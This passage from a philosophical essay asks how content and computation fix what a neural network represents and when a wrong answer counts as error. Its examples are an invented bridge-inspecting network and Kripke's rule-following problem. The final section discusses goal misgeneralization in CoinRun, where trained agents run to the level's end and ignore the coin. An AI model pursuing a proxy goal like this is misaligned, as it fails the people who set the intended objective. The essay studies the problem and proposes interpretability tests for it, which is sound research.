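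Egan also disputes Burge's reading of Marr. Marr used a formula to describe what the retina computes and called that description adequate. He warned that the elements he called "edges" and "bars" don't individually correspond to physical features. Shagrir noted in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) that most philosophers deny that content determines which computation a system performs, so Egan's view is closer to the majority view.

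A harder problem for Egan is that the mathematical function may also depend on content. Shagrir describes a gate with only two voltages, whose output is high if at least one input is high. If high means "true", the gate computes OR. If low means "true", it computes AND. Suppose the inputs come from pressure sensors on the left and right of a robot's hand. In one robot, high voltage represents pressure, so a high output represents pressure on at least one side. In another, low voltage represents pressure, so a low output represents pressure on both sides. OR explains what the gate does for the first robot, and AND explains what it does for the second. If Egan counts the gate as the same in both robots, Shagrir argues, then the mathematical function becomes a gloss too.

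Facchin (2024) objects in *Troubles with Mathematical Contents* that Egan's mathematical contents don't meet widely accepted requirements for any theory of content. But neither objection affects predictions about the gate's behaviour, because the two descriptions predict the same voltages.

Egan's account of glosses has also attracted criticism. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan discusses a state in a frog's brain that correlates with flies, with food, and with small dark moving things. A theorist may choose any of these as the state's content, depending on whether they are studying the frog's ecological niche, its survival, or how it catches prey. A commenter replied that calling something a prey-catching mechanism is already an interpretation. Egan accepts that we use content to describe the ability we want to explain, but denies that the explanation must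 also use content. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, disagrees, arguing that content has a role in the explanation and treating neural activity as a source of information about the environment for later systems.

### How training could give states content

If content does matter, we need to know where a network's content comes from. In Burge's example, the creature's normal environment supplies it. For an artificial network, the obvious equivalent is training.

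In Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), an outcome is one of a system's "task functions" if the system can produce it from a range of inputs and in varied conditions, and if some process has stabilised the behaviour that leads to it. Natural selection can stabilise behaviour, and so can learning from feedback, when a behaviour persists because it led to that outcome in the past. On Shea's account, an internal state represents a condition in the world if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome.

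Suppose training adjusts a network's weights according to how well it detects cracks in photographs. An internal state that correlates with cracks would represent cracks, because the correlation explains the success that shaped the weights. If the weights stay fixed after training and a shadow later causes the same state, the state still represents a crack, but falsely. Further training on photographs with such shadows could change what the state represents.

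Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look outside the system for its content. They describe an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. The bank says this number measures how creditworthy she is, and she asks why it means that. SmartCredit's training seems relevant to her question, but its weights don't. The designers trained it on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to judge people's political affiliation or favourite films.

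Cappelen and Dever base their answer on externalist theories, which hold that the meaning of a word or thought depends partly on facts outside the person who uses it. For example, Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because of a causal history that goes back to when that person was first given the name. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories rely too much on features of human speakers, so they look for more general versions that could apply to AI systems. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its causal history. This suggests that if SmartCredit scored applicants in a country where financial records look very different, its outputs would still be credit scores, even if most were wrong.

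Training history doesn't settle every question about what a network's states represent. SmartCredit was trained to agree with human assessors, so its output might represent the risk that an applicant won't repay, or the score that an assessor would give. These could differ for new applicants. The networks trained on parentheses have the same problem, because equal counts and proper nesting always occurred together in training. If a state correlates with both properties, the training record alone can't show which one it represents. Testing the state on inputs that have only one of the properties would help, but it might show only which property the network detects, not which one it was supposed to detect.

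### One network on two new bridges

We can use an invented network to compare these views. The network inspects concrete bridges for cracks and receives two photographs of each patch. For each photograph, its early layers produce a low signal if there is no thin dark line, a medium signal if there is a faint one, and a high signal if there is a sharp one. The next layer combines the two signals in the same way as Shagrir's device, and an alarm rings if the result is high.

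All the training photographs come from cloudy days, when sharp lines are cracks and faint lines are stains. The alarm should ring only if both photographs show a crack, so AND is a natural description of the last step in training.

The network's owners now use it, with the same weights, on two new bridges. On a sunny bridge, cables cast thin shadows that cause high signals, so the alarm rings when there is no crack. On a hazy bridge, cracks appear as faint lines and cause only medium signals, while stains are too faint to appear. The alarm never rings there, so the engineers reset it to ring for medium results as well as high ones. It now rings if at least one photograph shows a crack.

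None of these philosophers discusses such a network, and Burge was writing about psychology, so the table applies their views to a new case.

| View | Sunny bridge | Hazy bridge, after the engineers reset the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo | Same computation | Same computation |
| Egan | Same mathematical function, but the gloss "crack" is now wrong | Same mathematical function, if we define it for all three levels, with a new gloss for medium signals |
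| Piccinini | Still AND | OR, because the alarm treats medium and high alike |
| Shagrir | Still AND | OR, if medium signals now represent cracks |
| Burge | Same kind of state, now false | A different kind of state, if medium signals now represent cracks |

The sunny bridge is a typical case of a network failing on unfamiliar inputs, and on all five views the network can still be running the same algorithm. The views differ over how to describe the false alarms. On Burge's view, the high signal falsely represents a crack. On Egan's, the network computes its usual function, and we call the result a mistake because we want the network to find cracks.

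The views differ on which algorithm the network runs on the hazy bridge. For Piccinini, the algorithm changes when the engineers reset the alarm, while for Shagrir it changes only if the content of the medium signals changes, and it isn't obvious when that happens. On Shea's account, the signals would keep the content they got from training until some new process stabilised a different use. The engineers' decision to keep the network because the reset alarm finds cracks might be such a process. Until then, a medium signal from a crack would falsely represent that there is no crack, and the network would still compute AND.

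### What an experiment could settle

Experiments could test several of the facts these descriptions rely on. Researchers could patch signals from the hazy photographs into runs on the cloudy ones. If the combined results match the table of low, medium and high values, the last step still works as before. If they don't, the AND and OR descriptions may both be wrong, whichever view of content is right.

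Researchers could also find out what causes the signals by editing photographs to add a crack without a shadow, or a shadow without a crack. They could learn how the wider system groups the signals by replacing a medium result with a low one and seeing whether the alarm changes. This would answer Piccinini's question for each setting of the alarm.

Even claims about training history can be partly tested. Researchers can train new copies of the network on the same photographs, but with labels unrelated to cracks. If the signal for sharp lines no longer develops, that is evidence that the original network developed it because it helped to find cracks. If the signal still develops, the network may detect sharp lines for some more general reason, which weakens the case that the signal represents cracks.

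No experiment can show whether content is part of a computation or only a gloss on it. Egan and Burge could agree about the weights, the training and the cause of every signal, and so predict the same alarms on every bridge, but still disagree about how to classify the states.

Now suppose a second network has the same weights, but its designers trained it to find shadows, on photographs in which every sharp line was a shadow. On Shea's account, its high signals represent shadows, so on the sunny bridge they are true while the first network's are false. Every ablation and patch would have the same effect on both networks, and we could tell them apart only by their training records.

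## Is a wrong answer on a new input an error, or the correct running of another algorithm?

An answer can be wrong for the task that a network's designers had in mind or for the algorithm that the network runs. If a network trained to return its input returns 2 for 12, it has failed at the task. It has also run its algorithm incorrectly if that algorithm is "return x", but not if it is "return the last digit of x".

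### A rule that agrees with addition so far

Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum you have done fits this suggestion, and if it is right, you should have answered 5.

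The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants you full knowledge of your past behaviour and your own mind, then asks which of those facts makes it true that you meant plus. The challenge therefore doesn't depend on faulty memory. Remembering an instruction, such as a rule for carrying digits, doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too.

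Kripke had two objections to the natural reply, which is that you were already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. This reply looks especially strong for a trained network, because researchers can find out its dispositions by running it.

The first is that dispositions are finite. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only on numbers too large for you to have any disposition to add. The same argument applies to a network, using numbers too long for it to accept as input. Boghossian (1989) replies in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that claims about dispositions usually assume ideal conditions. We can say how an ideal gas would behave without knowing everything else that would be true if ideal gases existed. But we can't say that a tortoise is able to overtake a hare because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster, and nobody has a general account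 of which idealisations are acceptable. To claim that a network would add longer numbers if it could accept them, we have to assume that enlarging its input is more like the gas case than the tortoise case.

The second objection is more serious for networks. If your rule is whatever you are disposed to do, you can never break it. Someone who regularly forgets to carry when adding would be correctly following a rule that doesn't include carrying. Likewise, if a complete table of a network's outputs defines its algorithm, none of those outputs can count as an error.

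Kripke also rejected the suggestion that a person is a machine that embodies addition. Machines break down, and we can't tell a breakdown from normal running unless we already know which function the machine is supposed to compute.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The same problem arises for a single word or internal state. In Boghossian's example, you apply the word "horse" to horses, but on a dark night you would also apply it to certain cows. We would normally say that you mistook the cow for a horse. But if the word means whatever you are disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and you were right about the cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted meaning joins two conditions with "or". Jerry Fodor's work made it well known.

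A forum dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, applies the problem to interpretability. Suppose a direction in an image network's activation space is usually active for horses and sometimes for cows at night. A researcher who labels directions by what activates them might conclude that this one has several unrelated meanings. But the direction might have one meaning, "horse", which the network sometimes wrongly applies to cows.

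One commenter on the dialogue suggests checking what the observer predicts next. If an observer in the "horse" state confidently predicts that a torch would reveal a horse, the observer was wrong about the cow. If the observer gives even odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" accurately describes the state.

This test is useful for networks that make predictions, because it shows how later layers treat the state. But to use it, we must already know what the predictions mean. If a later state means "brown fur, or a cow in poor light", that prediction was correct too. The test is most reliable when we can compare the prediction directly with what happens next, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video.

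### Fixing content during a learning period

Any theory on which states represent by carrying information has trouble explaining error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If states had to carry information to represent, they could never misrepresent.

Dretske's answer, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was to separate learning from what comes afterwards. During a learning period, the pupil's "horse" state comes to occur only when a horse is present, and this fixes its content. Later, a cow can trigger the state, and the state then falsely represents a horse. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, writes the strict version of the requirement as

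P(F|N) = 1

which means that during learning, whenever the state N occurs, the condition F holds.

The learning period closely resembles training on a fixed distribution. In both, examples shape a state, the shaping stops, and the state is then applied to whatever inputs follow. On the strict version of the learning-period account, a state can misrepresent only in an environment unlike the one that shaped it, so every misrepresentation would involve something like an OOD input.

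Fodor objected in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that what would have triggered the state during learning also counts. Even if no cow appeared on a dark night during the lessons, one would have triggered the state. So the state already depended on "horse or cow on a dark night", and the pupil's later response to a cow on a dark night is correct.

One could reply that a teacher would have corrected the pupil, and the state would have changed. With a network, researchers can test both claims. They can show a cow at night to a copy of the network saved during training and see whether the state occurs. They can also add such cows to the training data, train again, and see whether the new network learns to tell them apart. But the second experiment shows what a different history would have produced, and it isn't obvious why that should determine what a state means in the original network.

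The comparison between a learning period and a training distribution also fails in several ways:

- Learners make mistakes while they learn. Buckner points out that a state is almost never perfectly correlated with its content during training. Networks also get some familiar inputs wrong, and the strict version can't count those answers as misrepresentations.
- A training distribution includes inputs that could have come up but didn't. A cow at night may be a rare member of the distribution and absent from the sample, so it isn't clear whether it falls inside the learning period.
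- Learning may not end. Buckner notes that people go on improving their skills for decades, and developers often train a network further after its first release.
- The strict version can't choose between two conditions that always occur together in training, as they did for the networks trained on parentheses.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied less on perfect correlation. Learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates something useful, and indicating that thing becomes the state's function. This allows for mistakes during learning but makes the content less definite. Buckner considers a state that makes a bird peck. His candidates for its content are much the same as Egan's for the frog, such as flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Each is related to the bird's reward, so the reward doesn't single out one as the content.

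### Three conditions for representation

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) asks what researchers should show before they claim that a network represents some property. Geiger and colleagues summarise the answer as three conditions on a state R and a property P, for a given task:

1. Information: R carries information about P.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
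3. Misrepresentation: R could misrepresent P.

They illustrate these with the symbolic algorithm for comparing two pairs, where B2 records whether the items in the second pair match. Suppose the items are two smiling faces. B2 should be 1, but an experimenter sets it to 0. The algorithm then treats the faces as different, so its answer is wrong if it compared the first pair correctly.

The third condition is controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for the narrower purpose of identifying beliefs.

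To classify wrong answers, we need error to be possible, or the disjunction problem returns. But the condition requires only that R could misrepresent P, so it doesn't determine which of a network's answers are errors. Even the experiment with the smiling faces shows a misrepresentation only if we already accept that B2 represents sameness.

### When a less accurate algorithm explains more

Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the symbolic algorithm except on one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. Strictly speaking, the network implements a version of the algorithm that includes this exception, and that version gives the wrong answer when it runs correctly. We can call the answer an error only if we prefer the original algorithm, even though it describes the network less accurately.

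They offer two possible reasons for preferring it. The system around the network may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the network moves towards the original algorithm as an ideal. Or simpler algorithms may generally predict more. They conclude that, for intermediate states, misrepresentation seems possible only if we may sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm.

New cases can help us choose between descriptions of what a network computes. Suppose a network adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and gets 450 of the 10,000 possible sums wrong. "Addition" correctly predicts 95.5% of its answers, and "addition, except for these 450 sums" predicts all of them. Both make the same predictions for larger numbers, so the list of exceptions makes the description longer without improving its predictions there. If the wrong answers have no pattern, it is reasonable to call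 them errors.

Now suppose the 450 sums are exactly those in which a carry from the ones column should cause a second carry from the tens column. For 47 + 58, the network answers 5 instead of 105. One short rule fits all 10,000 answers and also predicts the network's answers to new sums: add column by column, but carry only if a column's own two digits, not counting any incoming carry, add up to at least 10.

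| Description | Accuracy up to 99 | Prediction for 447 + 258 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95.5% | 705 |
| Addition with 450 listed exceptions | 100% | 705 |
| Carry only if the column's own digits come to at least 10 | 100% | 605 |

If the network answers 605, and the rule that gives 605 also predicts its answers on other large numbers, the best explanation is that the network is running a faulty rule correctly. The answer is still an error if the task is addition.

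A failure on new inputs can also lead us to narrow what we think an internal state represents. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces but fails with arrows. They would conclude that the child's internal state represents at best sameness within some limited domain, rather than sameness in general. On this view, the child fails with arrows because they lack a general concept of sameness, not because they misapply one.

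On this approach, whether a network runs the same algorithm on old and new inputs depends partly on which description explains more. Geiger and colleagues accept that good explanations depend on people's goals and on what they already know. They also cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to generalise in ways that favour short descriptions, which gives some reason to expect simple descriptions to extend to new cases.

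One limit of the criterion is that a rule's simplicity depends on the available vocabulary. In a language with a word for quus but none for plus, addition would need the longer definition. The simplest description can also fail in the cases that matter, as the symbolic algorithm does when one difference is more than 199 times the other.

Appealing to simplicity would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic either. Kripke argued that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. Researchers who mainly want to predict a network's answers can leave that dispute open, because they can still test which description predicts those answers better on new inputs.

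### Learning from mistakes

Buckner bases a state's content on the first of Geiger and colleagues' two reasons, the tendency towards correction. On this forward-looking view, a state represents whatever in its environment it would most probably come to track better through error-correcting learning. What it tracked in the past or tracks now doesn't determine its content.

Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her history doesn't show that her concept excluded tigers. But like most children, she would probably learn to tell them apart once she discovered the mistake. Buckner concludes that her concept already meant "cat" and that she wrongly applied it to the tiger.

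The learner must be able to detect such mistakes without already knowing the right answer. Suppose a plastic decoy triggers an animal's "duck" state. From earlier experience, the animal expects quacking and feathers. If neither appears, it has evidence of an error and can give more weight to quacking in future. The animal tends to keep revisions that reduce such surprises.

A frog, by contrast, snaps at both flies and small pellets. Fodor observed that it will always do so, because it can't tell them apart. Buckner concludes that an animal that can't correct its responses lacks the richer content, such as "fly", that a flexible learner can have.

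Buckner argues that this view can settle disputes that observing past behaviour can't. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching, which could mean that they represent seeing, or only that they respond to the direction of the other bird's gaze. In a 2016 experiment, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to use a peephole to find food that a person had hidden. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole and heard recorded sounds of another raven, they behaved as if it could see them, although there was no gaze to respond to. Buckner takes this as evidence that they had represented seeing all along, though some sceptics are still unconvinced.

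A network with frozen weights, like the frog, can't make lasting revisions. Buckner says in a note that if an agent can't improve even with strong evidence of its mistakes, we shouldn't attribute to its states any content beyond what it can distinguish at its best. Suppose a frozen network that inspects bridges responds the same way to cracks and shadows. By this standard, its state means something like "thin dark line", so it makes no mistake when it responds to a shadow, even though its owners get a false alarm.

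This has the odd consequence that freezing the weights would change what a state represents without changing any step of the processing. We could avoid this by asking how the state would change if training resumed, since a frozen network could still learn, which a frog seems unable to do. But the answer would then depend on the kind of training. Buckner sets aside learning from labels because whoever supplies them already knows what counts as correct, which is what the theory has to explain. Learning to predict the next input is a better fit, since that input reveals the error.

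Buckner mentions that Bielecka and Miłkowski (2019) require only that a system can detect its errors. A frozen network might meet this weaker requirement, for instance if a later layer detects a conflict between two earlier states, even though the network would make the same mistake the next time.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment with a simple video game shows how these views apply to a trained network. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

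*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent could have been trying to reach the coin and failing, or just trying to go right, which it did. Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. If the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, its abilities have failed. If it misses the coin but reaches the end, they call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent is still competent but pursues the wrong goal.

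The share of coins collected is a poor guide to the agent's goal, because an agent can run into a coin on its way to the end. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The agent ran straight past the coin rather than seeking it out.

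Other experiments varied the training. As Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels, agents became less likely to miss it and run to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in it. So a small change in training was enough to separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. But these agents had different weights, so their success doesn't show that the original agent was already seeking coins.

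The table applies each view to the original agent. Apart from Langosco and colleagues, none of these writers was discussing this case.

| View | Was the agent seeking the coin? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is whatever the agent is disposed to reach | No, it was going right and succeeded | Its behaviour on more levels |
| Dretske's strict version | Undecided, because the coin was always at the end during learning | None from the training record, which never separates the two |
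| Fodor's objection to Dretske | No, if the agent would also have run past a misplaced coin during training | Tests of copies saved during training |
| Harding | Only if a state carries information about the coin and guides the agent's movement | Changing that state to see whether the agent changes course |
| Geiger and colleagues | Probably not, because "go right" predicts more of its behaviour on new levels | Levels on which the two descriptions predict different routes |
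| Buckner | No, if frozen weights rule out revision, and possibly yes if they don't | Further training of the same agent with the coin in new places |

Shea's account of task functions gives some support to calling the behavior an error. Training rewarded collecting the coin, so running past it could count as a failure. But during training, reaching the end of the level led to the reward just as reliably.

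On present evidence, "go right" is the better description, mainly because it predicts what the agent does when the two goals conflict. But the coin was always beside a wall, so the agent might instead have an internal state that guides it towards the coin but responds mostly to the wall. It would then run past a coin in the open because it failed to recognise the coin. Under Langosco and colleagues' categories, this would still be goal misgeneralization, because the categories depend on where the agent ends up.

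Researchers could test this by putting a similar wall in the middle of a level, with a way past it, and the coin somewhere else. An agent that simply goes right should continue past the wall, while one that takes the wall for the coin should stop there or keep trying to reach something. They could also remove the coin and watch what the agent does at the end of the level. If it turned back to search, that would be evidence that it seeks the coin. Staying at the wall would be less informative, because in training the level always ended when the agent reached the coin.

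A probe for the coin's position would need levels with the coin in many places, because on the training levels, where the coin is always at the end, the probe could succeed by detecting the end of the level. Suppose researchers find an internal state that encodes the coin's position, and patch it from a level where the coin is on a high ledge into one where the coin is on the ground. If the agent then jumps towards a similar ledge, it uses information about the coin's position, and "go right" is at best an incomplete description of its algorithm. If its route never changes, however the researchers alter the state, the agent may detect the coin without using it to decide where to go.
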